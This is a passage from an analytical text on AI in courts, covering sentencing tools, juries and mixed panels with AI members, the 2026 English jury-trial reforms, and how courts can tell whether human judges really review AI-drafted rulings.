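### What a fixed tariff leaves to decide

If the law fixes the penalty, a judge may seem to have nothing left to decide once the offender admits the offence. American legislatures can fix even very severe penalties. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. The human judge who passed that sentence could not have shown mercy, so requiring a human judge does not protect offenders from harsh penalties fixed by law.

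Most tariffs allow more discretion than this. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years normally gets a ban of at least six months, but the court can shorten or drop it if the ban would cause "exceptional hardship". Adding up the points is simple, but deciding whether it is exceptional for a carer to lose the car she uses to visit her disabled father takes the judgment and mercy that a fixed rule seems to remove. An AI judge could impose the standard ban on drivers who claim no hardship and send the rest to a magistrate.

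A fixed fine also punishes people unequally. To someone who earns $400 a day, $60 is a nuisance, and to someone on $40 a day, it is a day and a half's pay. Germany and Finland deal with this in many criminal cases by using day fines. The court chooses a number of days, d, to reflect the seriousness of the offence and multiplies it by an amount, i, based on the offender's daily income:

fine = d × i.

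In an invented example, ten days would cost one offender $400 and the other $4,000. The formula suits a mixed court well because a human can decide blame by choosing d, and the AI judge only has to calculate i from tax records.

In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a judge can't send someone to prison for not paying a fine without first asking why he didn't pay. If he made a genuine effort to pay, the judge has to consider alternatives to prison. So even if an AI judge imposed the fine, a human has to look at the case before he can be sent to prison for not paying.

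### Losing a licence, a home or a benefit

Many official decisions hurt people far more than a fine does but are not penalties in law. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes penalties from other decisions mainly by their purpose. According to the court, demolishing a house built without planning permission can be a penalty, and so can a small fine for failing to declare employment to a social-security office. But disciplinary proceedings that could end with a lawyer losing the right to practise were not criminal, partly because the rules applied only to lawyers.

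Purpose is a sensible test, because the same loss can be a punishment in one case and not in another. If a welfare office stops a woman's benefit because her income has risen above the limit, it isn't blaming her for anything, and an AI system can compare her income with the limit. If it stops the benefit for three months because she missed an appointment, it is penalising her. She may have been in hospital, and the official who decides whether that excuses her is judging her conduct. Similarly, evicting a tenant for unpaid rent is mainly meant to return the flat to its owner, while evicting a tenant for bad behaviour comes closer to punishment.

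But a court shouldn't reserve humans only for penalties, because losing the money for food harms a person even when nobody blames her. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before New York stopped someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. A mixed court should therefore send a case to a human if the decision condemns someone for doing wrong, unless the penalty is small and she can easily have a human decide the case again. It should also do so if the decision could cause serious harm before a human could reverse it. Most evictions and many benefit cuts would meet this second condition.

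### AI in sentencing

China has gone further than most countries in using software to help judges choose sentences. Its sentencing guidelines make this fairly easy because, for common crimes, a judge picks a starting point, adjusts it for the facts of the offence, and then adds or subtracts percentages for circumstances such as surrendering to the police. Software can extract these facts from the case file, find similar cases and suggest a term.

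The guidelines still leave several choices to the judge. Surrender can reduce the sentence by up to 40 per cent, so a baseline of 24 months could become anything from 14.4 to 24 months. The judge can then adjust the result by up to 20 per cent after considering the case as a whole. A program that suggests a single number has already made these choices.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI stating that an AI system may not decide a case in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The system's results are only for reference, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users may stop using the system at any time. On paper, then, AI only assists judges in sentencing. But some Chinese courts use software that warns when a draft judgment departs from similar cases. A judge may find it safer to follow the software if her superiors see the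 warning.

The best-known American case is older and concerns a simpler tool. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

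In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that judges could consider a risk score but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing a score also had to warn judges about its limits, including that it relied on data about groups and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it did not settle the issue nationally, and American courts continued to use risk scores.

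A risk score fits badly with the idea that punishment expresses blame. It estimates what an offender may do in future, partly from what other people with similar records did, and he can't be blamed for either. A program that proposes a sentence for the crime he committed fits that idea better, but a judge is more tempted to defer to it because it gives her a sentence she can adopt.

Some defendants have won access to the evidence behind a score. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man was entitled to the full risk assessment a judge had used to set his probation conditions. A mixed court should likewise give the defendant the program's draft sentence and the facts it used before the judge decides.

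## A single judge, a jury or a mixed panel

A mixed court that sends a case to humans still has to choose who will decide it. A defendant who denies a burglary charge could face one judge, a jury of twelve, or a panel of judges and citizens. The choice affects his chance of acquittal, how long he waits, and whether anyone has to explain the verdict to him. It also affects the AI system's role, because the system could have a vote on a panel.

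### How five countries use citizens

In England and Wales, officials pick jurors at random from the electoral register. Twelve of them hear the evidence, deliberate without the judge and decide only whether the defendant is guilty. The judge explains the law to them beforehand and passes sentence afterwards. Federal criminal juries in the United States work in much the same way.

Germany, France and Japan use mixed panels, which decide both guilt and sentence. German lay judges serve for five years and sit on many cases, while French and Japanese citizens serve for a single trial or a short series. The table covers the courts that try serious crimes.

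| Court | Who sits | Votes needed to convict | Written reasons | Can the accused choose a judge alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Crown Court | 12 citizens | All 12, or at least 10 once two hours have passed | No | No |
| US federal court | 12 citizens | All 12 | No | Yes, if the prosecution and the court agree |
| German regional court | 3 judges (sometimes 2) and 2 lay judges | Two-thirds, so 4 of 5 | Yes | No |
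| French assize court | 3 judges and 6 citizens | 7 of 9 | Yes, briefly | No |
| Japanese district court | 3 judges and 6 citizens | 5 of 9, including at least one judge and one citizen | Yes | No |

Under these voting rules, a group's power doesn't depend only on how many seats it has. Germany's two lay judges can block a conviction even if all three professionals want one. In France, a conviction needs at least four of the six citizens, and the citizens need at least one judge. In Japan, five citizens can force an acquittal, and so can all three judges together. Japan also requires the majority to include a judge and a citizen, but only the judge requirement can affect the verdict, because three judges can't reach five votes without a citizen anyway.

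Lay judges on mixed panels rarely vote against the professional judges. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel, who studied German criminal courts around 1970, found that lay judges changed the verdict in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The professionals know the law and have read the file, so the lay judges tend to defer to them. To limit this, German law requires lay judges to vote before the professionals and the presiding judge to vote last.

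Juries avoid this problem by deliberating without a judge, but this leaves nobody trained to write reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury need not give reasons, as long as the accused can understand the verdict in other ways, such as through precise questions put to the jurors. France began requiring written reasons from its assize courts soon afterwards.

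On a mixed panel, a professional judge usually writes the reasons for the verdict, even when outvoted by the citizens. German lawyers use the term "suicide judgment" for reasons that an outvoted judge deliberately writes badly so that a higher court will overturn the verdict. A court that let its AI system draft the reasons for a panel of citizens would face a milder version of this risk. The draft might justify the verdict with arguments the citizens never considered, and they might sign it because it read well.

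### Whether several deciders beat one

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for using more than one decider in 1785. Suppose that three people vote on a question with one right answer, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the rest is the chance that exactly two are. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time (0.343 + 0.441). Larger groups do better still, but only if the individual members are right more than half the time:

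| Each member is right | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Real jurors are not independent in Condorcet's sense. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool them all, and they talk to each other before voting. Discussion can help if one juror noticed a date the others missed, but it can also spread one confident juror's mistake.

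Copies of a single AI model are a much more extreme case of judges sharing mistakes. If three copies are each right 70 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time. If they share their mistakes in only half of all cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time. A government could advertise a panel of nine AI judges that was no more accurate than one, if all nine made the same mistakes.

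Models from different companies should share fewer mistakes, but they can still have the same weakness. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 had decided the cases in the Colorado study by majority vote, they would have recognised only about 7 per cent of those with missing facts, even assuming that their errors were independent. GPT-5.2 recognised about four times as many on its own.

A majority vote is also less accurate than the court's best member alone if that member is much better than the others. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time and sits with two humans who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8 per cent of the time, so the court would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the humans. Condorcet's theorem would then give no reason to keep them, though no AI system has shown such an advantage on disputed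 facts.

### Giving an AI system a vote

Japan's rule that at least one judge and one citizen must vote for a conviction looks like a promising model for a panel with an AI member. A mixed court could perhaps require both a human and an AI system to agree before it convicts.

If a court kept Japan's six citizens but replaced the three judges with three copies of one model, the copies could convict with the support of only two citizens. They could also block a conviction that all six citizens supported. Japan's judges have the same powers, but they have to agree with each other to use them. If each judge independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly voting to acquit a guilty person, all three will make that mistake in only 2.7 per cent of such cases, compared with 30 per cent for three identical copies with the same error rate.

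A single AI member is easier to control, though the result depends heavily on the rule:

| Panel | Votes needed to convict | Can the AI and one human convict? | Can the humans convict without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, one AI | Any two | Yes | Yes |
| Two humans, one AI | Two, including the AI and a human | Yes | No |
| Two humans, one AI | Two, including both humans | No | Yes |
| Three humans, one AI | Any three | No | Yes, if all three agree |

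The Japanese rule, in the second row, is the worst of the four for human control. The AI system can convict with one human's vote, while two humans who agree can't convict without it. Under the third rule, the AI system's vote never changes the verdict, so it could give advice instead of voting.

The fourth rule is the most defensible in a criminal case. If the three humans are unanimous, their verdict stands. If they split two to one for conviction, the AI system decides the verdict. If they split two to one for acquittal, the defendant is acquitted whatever the AI does. Compared with a simple majority vote of the three humans, the AI can therefore change a conviction to an acquittal but not the reverse.

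That protection also lets more guilty defendants go free. If all four members are right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, adding the AI cuts the chance of convicting an innocent defendant from 21.6 to 8.4 per cent, but raises the chance of acquitting a guilty one from 21.6 to 34.8 per cent. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should accept this trade-off, unless nearly all defendants are guilty. A victim whose attacker went free because of the AI's vote might not accept it, and no one could answer her questions about that vote.

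The calculation also assumes that the humans decide independently. If they see the AI's vote first and tend to follow it, they will also tend to repeat its mistakes. A possible remedy, modelled on the German voting order, is to reveal the AI's vote only after every human has written down a verdict.

This asymmetry doesn't apply to civil cases. If a tenant and a landlord dispute a deposit, blocking a decision in favor of one helps the other, so neither side is an obviously safe one for the AI to vote for. A court would do better to let the humans decide alone.

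### Trials with AI jurors

In 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school staged a simulated juvenile trial based on a real case. The only jurors were three AI systems, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, which exchanged arguments over several rounds. According to the trial psychologist Nordstrom, in *The future of automated justice*, they changed some of their views in response to one another and agreed after 13 minutes that the defendant was not guilty. The human who decided the original case had reached the opposite result.

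In *From Brainstorming to Juror?*, a post on the website of one of the university's law journals, Lynn (2025) was less impressed by the deliberation. Each system recalled the law and the evidence in remarkable detail, but all three got stuck on whether the defendant had been an accomplice or merely present. They seem to have ignored whether he knew the other people involved, which a jury might have used to infer his intent. Three human jurors could make the same mistake, but the reason for having several is that one of them might ask such an obvious question.

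Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 93 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right only 70 per cent of the time. The repetitive deliberation suggests these three were not fully independent, at least by the end.

One trial can't show much about AI jurors in general. The organisers had no way to know whether the AI jurors or the original decision-maker got the facts right, and Nordstrom points out that human juries often disagree about the same case. A more useful experiment would run the same trial a hundred times, changing the AI jurors' speaking order, and compare the results with those of many human mock juries. It would also need cases with a known answer, such as staged incidents. The simulated trial is some evidence that AI systems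 can imitate the form of a deliberation, but weaker evidence that courts should rely on the result.

Nordstrom has also used AI focus groups to help prepare real cases for trial. One of them emailed him to ask for an exhibit that he had shown the human group but forgotten to supply. The Colorado systems usually missed gaps of this kind, though one anecdote doesn't show how often an AI jury would notice them. He still recommends that humans make the final decision.

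Lynn suggests that AI might be more useful for avoiding trials, by helping the two sides negotiate a plea or a settlement. This would save money, but most American cases already end without a trial. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that 97 per cent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas. An AI system that made pleas easier could leave even fewer cases for juries, whose role the Constitution protects.

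### What citizens add besides accuracy

#### The weight of a verdict

Sonali Chakravarti, who teaches government at Wesleyan University, argues that finding someone guilty should be hard. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, she describes jurors as connected to the defendant, the victim and everyone else the crime affected. They imagine being on trial themselves and fear hurting an innocent person. She believes a machine that removed this unease would remove part of what makes the verdict legitimate.

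She distinguishes between the quantity and the quality of doubt. An AI system can report that it is 90 per cent confident. Jurors have to work out what kind of doubt they have, because more discussion might resolve some doubts, while others come from a gap in the prosecution's case. The distinction is useful, but software can already identify some kinds of doubt. For example, the structured method in the Colorado study listed exactly which facts were missing.

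Her argument about responsibility is harder to answer. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared for their souls if they wrongly condemned someone. Whitman thought unanimity comforted jurors because twelve people could share the moral burden. An AI system can apply the standard of proof, but it has none of the fear or moral burden that the standard originally helped people face.

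Sharing the burden, however, may leave no juror feeling fully responsible for the verdict, and none of them has to defend it in public. A single judge who signs her name to a conviction is easier to hold to account. Chakravarti's argument from unanimity also doesn't apply to every jury, since an English jury can convict by ten votes to two.

Most of this supports having a human decide, but not necessarily a citizen, because judges can lie awake over a case too. G. K. Chesterton gave a reason to prefer citizens in *The Twelve Men* (1909), an essay he wrote after jury service. He thought judges and police officers can go wrong without being cruel or stupid, because they get used to the work and stop seeing the particular man in front of them. A juror who has never been in a courtroom before still sees him. An AI judge that has processed a million files never had this freshness, and German lay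 judges, who serve for years, presumably lose some of it.

#### Acquitting against the law

An English or American jury can acquit someone who has plainly broken the law. English lawyers often call this jury equity, and Americans call it nullification. The power dates from *Bushell's Case* (1670). A London jury had refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead for preaching in the street, and the court fined the jurors and jailed those who refused to pay. A higher court freed Edward Bushell, one of the jurors, and established that judges can't punish jurors for their verdict.

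Juries still occasionally use their power to acquit against a judge's direction on the law. In 1985 the civil servant Clive Ponting admitted giving an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship during the Falklands War. The judge told the jury, in effect, that he had no defence in law, but the jury acquitted him.

Juries can acquit people they believe are guilty only because they don't give reasons and the prosecution normally can't appeal against an acquittal. Mixed panels lack that protection. If a German panel wrote "he did it, but the law is unjust", the prosecutor could easily appeal. A mixed AI and human court that wanted to keep this power would therefore need a real jury for the cases where it matters, and couldn't limit jurors to answering separate questions of fact.

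Wolff's objection to letting one algorithm interpret the law in every case applies even more strongly to an AI juror with the power to acquit people who broke the law. A jury that acquits a protester decides only that case, and the next jury may convict, but a model that acquitted every such protester in the country would in effect repeal the law.

Jury equity also has an ugly history. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two white men who had murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The men later described the killing to a magazine for money. No rule can let jurors show mercy to a defendant without also letting them deny justice to a victim.

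#### A check on the state

Juries plausibly make it harder for a government to jail its critics, because it has to persuade twelve people whom it didn't choose, doesn't pay a salary and can't promote. The Jury Alliance, a British campaign group, calls juries a vital constitutional check on the government. It also claims that no jury will convict someone under an unjust law. That claim is far too strong, since juries convicted people under many laws that almost everyone now condemns.

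Random selection protects jurors from influence, and this matters more if the alternative is an AI judge, because no appointment procedure can protect software in the same way. To influence a thousand jury trials, a minister would have to influence about 12,000 people whose names he wouldn't know until each trial began, whereas somebody could influence a thousand AI decisions by changing one system.

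### What citizens cost

A three-day trial with twelve jurors takes up 36 working days of their time. The court also has to summon and select them, explain the law to them and replace any who fall ill. A half-day hearing on a contested $60 parking fine would take up six working days of jurors' time.

An expensive jury can end up protecting fewer people than a cheaper panel would, because governments find ways around trials that cost too much. France, for example, introduced courts of five professional judges and no jurors to try most crimes with a maximum sentence of 15 or 20 years, and extended them nationwide in 2023. One of these courts tried the well-known rape case against Dominique Pelicot and 50 other men in 2024.

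Citizens can also be biased. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied felony trials in two Florida counties. When the jury pool was entirely white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. This is strong evidence that a jury's composition matters, and it is encouraging because courts can change who is called for jury service more easily than they can change people's beliefs.

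Because juries do not usually give reasons for their verdicts, such bias is hard to prove in a particular case. American law generally stops jurors from testifying about their deliberations to overturn a verdict, though the Supreme Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) for clear evidence that a juror relied on racial stereotypes. A defendant who suspects less blatant bias usually cannot appeal on that basis. An AI judge's explanation may not reveal how it reached its decision either, but researchers can rerun the same case with only the defendant's race changed, which they cannot do with the jury that decided a case.

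### The English dispute over jury trial

England and Wales came close to replacing many juries with single judges in 2026. The Crown Court, where juries sit, had 80,829 cases waiting at the end of June, almost twice as many as in 2020, according to LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials*. Nearly a third had waited a year or more, as Legal Cheek's *Jury trial curbs scaled back in government u-turn* (2026) reported.

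Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommended a compromise in his review of the criminal courts. A judge and two magistrates, who are trained volunteers, would try cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. This resembles a German local court, where two lay judges can outvote the professional judge they sit with. Leveson also recommended that judges sit alone in some long and complex cases, such as fraud.

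David Lammy, then justice secretary, went further and proposed that a single judge should decide the cases Leveson would have given to a panel of three. The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which contained the plan, passed its first major vote in the House of Commons in March by 304 to 203. New Law Journal's *MPs dissent but deliver on jury trials* (2026) reported that 3,236 people, including 22 retired judges, had signed a letter against it.

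#### How much time juries take

Supporters of the plan argued mainly that it would be faster. In a committee debate in April (Hansard, 2026), one of them quoted the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Burnett, who was convinced that trying lower-level cases without a jury would save an "enormous" amount of time. The attorney general of Ontario, where judges often sit alone, had also given evidence that this was quicker.

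Both men have relevant experience, but neither gave a measurement. The Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that the government should have published more concrete evidence of the savings alongside the bill.

The saving also depends on how many trials switch from a jury to a judge alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge alone takes a fifth less time and that a quarter of trial time switches. The court would then save only 5 per cent of its trial time. That would help, but it wouldn't clear a backlog of 80,000 cases quickly, and any shortage of lawyers or courtrooms would remain.

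MPs also considered a clause, set out in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), that would have required the Lord Chancellor to report within 24 months on the court time saved and the change in the backlog. Under the clause, the reforms could also have expired. A legislature that introduced AI judges could usefully adopt both the reporting duty and the expiry provision, since a temporary law puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep it. Britain has used smaller juries temporarily before, when Parliament cut most juries from twelve people to seven during the Second World War and restored them afterwards.

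#### Why people defended them

Opponents cared about fairness as well as tradition. In 2022, 26 per cent of Black defendants who had a choice opted for the Crown Court, compared with 15 per cent of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations*. The Justice Committee warned that removing the choice could deepen Black people's mistrust of the courts. In Barrister Magazine's *‘Justice prevails’*, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, said that women and older people also choose juries more often than other groups.

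These figures measure trust, and a group could be wrong about which court treats it better. But Lammy's 2017 review of racial bias in the justice system found that English juries convicted defendants of different ethnic groups at similar rates. He praised juries for this, which made his later plan awkward to defend.

In Hansard's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate* (2026), the Green MP Siân Berry argued that ending the right to choose a jury would in effect abolish jury equity, the power of jurors to acquit on conscience even when the law points to guilt. She is right about the defendants who would lose their jury, since magistrates have to explain their decisions and the prosecution can challenge their legal errors. Juries would keep this power in the cases they still heard.

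The opposition is only partial evidence of what the public thinks. Lawyers led much of it, and barristers earn part of their living from jury trials. Still, many of the retired judges who signed the letter had spent years watching juries and had nothing to gain.

#### Where the bill stands

The government dropped the plan for single judges in early October (The Irish Times, *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash*, 2026). By then Andy Burnham had replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new justice secretary, Alex Norris, cited the "strength of feeling" against the plan and argued that the remaining reforms could start sooner because they needed less reorganisation.

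Those reforms are still substantial. According to the legal charity JUSTICE, the bill would let judges try long, technical fraud cases without a jury, and let ministers raise the longest sentence magistrates can impose from 12 months to 18 or 24. It would also end the defendant's right to insist on a jury for medium-level offences (see the section on asking for a human). The Conservative spokesman Nick Timothy said this restricted juries "by the back door".

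The bill's less well-known change to appeals may matter just as much. Someone convicted by magistrates can currently have the whole case heard again in the Crown Court. Under the bill, they would need permission to appeal, and the new hearing would cover only the issues on which they got permission. Defendants who lost their jury would therefore also lose their automatic right to a full rehearing. Each change might be tolerable alone, but a rehearing is most valuable to people who had less protection at their first trial.

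The Commons passed the amended bill on 13 October. It reached report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). It is not yet law, and the Lords can still amend it at this stage. They have stopped similar plans before. In 2000, according to The Independent, they voted 184 to 88 to block a bill that would have taken the right to choose a jury trial from about 18,000 defendants a year.

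#### Whether a defendant may refuse a jury

Three years later the Lords rejected another plan, by 210 votes to 136. The Independent's *Peers reject Blunkett's attempt to limit trial by jury* explains that the plan would have allowed trial by judge alone in several situations, including when the defendant asked for it. Opposition to that last option was surprising, because it seems to take nothing away from anyone.

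According to Hansard, Earl Russell defended the refusal in a debate that year by citing John Stuart Mill's argument that freedom doesn't include the freedom to give up one's freedom. Mill was writing about people who sell themselves into slavery. The comparison is strained, because a defendant who picks a judge for one trial can still choose differently next time. The refusal is easier to defend on the ground that long queues can push defendants to give up a jury, just as they can push litigants to accept an AI judge.

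From 1928, Japan let many defendants have a jury, but they could waive it, and most did. Parliament suspended the system in 1943. When Japan brought citizens back into trials in 2009, it didn't let defendants refuse them.

### Matching the humans to the case

A mixed court can use different human decision-makers for different cases. A single judge is enough for the driver's $60 fine and the tenant's deposit. The main objection to a single judge is that she may become hardened or careless, and an easy appeal to another judge is a cheaper remedy than a jury of twelve.

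Having citizens help decide a case is worth the expense when the defendant could go to prison, particularly if the charge involves protest or criticism of the government. A country with juries should keep them for these cases. A country without juries could use a panel of judges and citizens like France's, in which most of the citizens must agree to convict.

Leveson's panel of a judge and two magistrates would suit the cases in between, such as an assault that might lead to a year in prison. If the judge had to speak last, the panel could gain some of the benefit of independent judgment that Condorcet's theorem describes, without the expense of twelve jurors. But the courts would need enough volunteer magistrates. England had about 15,000 in 2025, and the Justice Committee called the government's target of 21,000 by 2029 unrealistic. The ministry replied that it had appointed 655 between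 April and June 2026, up from 384 in the same months of 2025.

An AI system could shorten jury trials without having a vote. It could organise the evidence, find a passage in the transcript or translate a document for a juror, and the parties could check its work. If it cut the length of a jury trial by a fifth, it would match the saving in the invented example above, and the defendant would still have a jury.

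## How to tell whether the human really decides

Suppose the driver asks for a human and later receives a ruling that upholds her fine. An AI system drafted the ruling, and a judge signed it without changing a word. He may have compared the shopkeeper's note with the warden's entry and found the draft convincing, or he may have read only the last line. The ruling looks the same in both cases, so a court that promises a human decision needs other evidence that the judge made one.

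### How a signature becomes a formality

A judge can stop deciding without meaning to. After forty good AI drafts in a row, checking the forty-first feels like a waste of time, and automation bias usually starts this way. A judge with this bias would accept wrong drafts almost as often as correct ones, but the court could detect that only if it knew which drafts were wrong.

Anchoring, in which a first answer or number pulls later judgments towards it, can affect even a judge who checks the draft. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one chose about five. A reasoned draft probably has a stronger effect than dice, since the judge has good grounds to take it seriously.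 In court data, anchoring would show up as awards and sentences closer to the draft's figure than the ones judges would have chosen on their own.

Caseload makes both problems worse. The Los Angeles County trial court has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, according to a press release from Learned Hand, a company that sells AI software to courts. That is about 2,000 cases per officer. Assuming, for illustration, that each officer works 1,700 hours a year, each case gets an average of 51 minutes, including any hearing. Saxena (2026) reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that panellists at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. A court could look for this effect by comparing how often judges change drafts on busy and quiet days.

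Rejecting an AI's draft ruling takes more work than accepting it. A judge can accept a draft with one click, but to reject it she has to write a new ruling and perhaps explain to a superior why she didn't follow the system. If this extra work deters judges, they will change complicated drafts less often than simple ones, even though the complicated drafts are more likely to be wrong.

#### A judge who signed fiction

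In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an emergency order against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. The order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that are not in the law. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, and that the court had published an early draft before anyone did the usual checks, according to Reason's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

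The judge replaced the order and then relied on the new version when he issued a longer-lasting injunction. But the new version also cited a nonexistent case, which came out only at the appeal hearing, according to the opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case to a different judge.

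Written rules don't reliably prevent this. Another federal judge, Julien Neals, withdrew an opinion after an intern used ChatGPT for research, even though he had banned it in his chambers. The federal courts' interim guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends checking everything it produces. But Reason reported that the office that runs the federal courts told a senator it doesn't systematically track such incidents.

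Judges can also sign orders without checking them when the court uses no AI. In March 2026 a California appeals court rebuked a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, according to a judge whom Saxena quotes.

These mistakes came to light because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A draft that cited real cases but ignored the shopkeeper's note couldn't be caught this way, so known scandals are probably a poor guide to how often judges sign rulings they haven't properly considered.

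### What override rates leave out

The easiest measure for a court to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the AI system's answer. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be alarming. A rate above zero is hard to interpret because it depends on the quality of the AI's drafts as well as on the judge.

Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong and c the share of those errors that the judge catches. If she never changes a correct draft, her override rate is e × c, and the share of wrong decisions that go out is e × (1 − c). Three very different courts can then have the same override rate:

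| Drafts that are wrong | Errors the judge catches | Override rate | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The judge in the first row is careful and has an excellent system, while the judge in the last row misses four errors out of five. To tell them apart, the court has to find out e or c another way.

Time spent per case has a similar weakness, since a file can stay open on a screen while the judge does something else. Very short times are more informative. A 40-page file contains perhaps 16,000 words, which most people need about an hour to read, so a judge who opens it and signs the draft 90 seconds later can't have read it.

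### Judges who see a risk score

The best evidence on how judges respond to AI comes from studies of risk assessment tools such as COMPAS, which the judge in the Loomis case consulted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their search was not exhaustive, and most of the studies are American, but they drew on several fields whose researchers rarely cite each other.

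The strongest study is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors that American courts use before trial. Judges received the assessment in some cases but not in others. Across 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time. But their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the assessment, and this held across race and gender.

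Judges would have made many of the recommended decisions without the assessment, so the 70 per cent figure alone does not show how much it influenced them. If, to use an invented figure, they would have made the recommended decision in 66 per cent of cases without it, seeing it raised agreement by only four percentage points. Courts should therefore compare agreement with and without the tool before drawing conclusions from the 70 per cent figure.

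The trial can't rule out a small effect. About 30 per cent of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers tracked, and at that rate a simple comparison of two equal groups would reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. The judges may also have been right to resist the tool's recommendations. The researchers found that the tool made more mistakes than judges who hadn't seen its recommendations, and that it was unnecessarily harsh about cash bail.

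In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that recommends keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Contrary to worries about automation bias, judges often overrode the tool, and its influence shrank over time. But judges who departed from its advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences.

A high override rate shows that humans are deciding, but not whether they decide well. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether 62 bail judges made good decisions when they overrode an algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances that it didn't use. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

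Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these findings should calm fears of automation bias. That seems fair for risk scores, because the judges in these studies clearly didn't treat the score as an order.

### Why a draft ruling may be harder to resist

The review deliberately excluded AI systems that draft documents, which put the judge in a different position. Following a risk score saves her almost no work, because the score covers only one question and she must still weigh the rest and write the decision. A complete draft covers every question, so she can save an hour by following it.

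The judge may also have little information that the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded information, and a judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is useful information that only the judge can observe and ε stands for distractions such as tiredness. At a bail hearing, U might include a defendant's remorse. But when a judge decides a motion on paper, she and the AI system have the same documents, so U is nearly empty and she has less independent reason to disagree. If she reads only the system's draft, she has less information than the system.

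A draft also shapes which questions she thinks about. If it discusses the hidden sign at length but leaves out the shopkeeper's note, she has to notice that the note is missing. A low risk score can't hide evidence in this way.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A judge can check a draft's citations, but she often can't see how a commercial risk score works. Judges have also relied on drafts from human clerks for generations, though a judge can ask a clerk why he left something out, and she learns over the years which clerks to double-check. In lie-detection experiments by Loconte and colleagues, people overruled an accurate AI system too often. On balance, drafts seem more likely than scores to replace the judge's own decision, but this needs testing with real judges.

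### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

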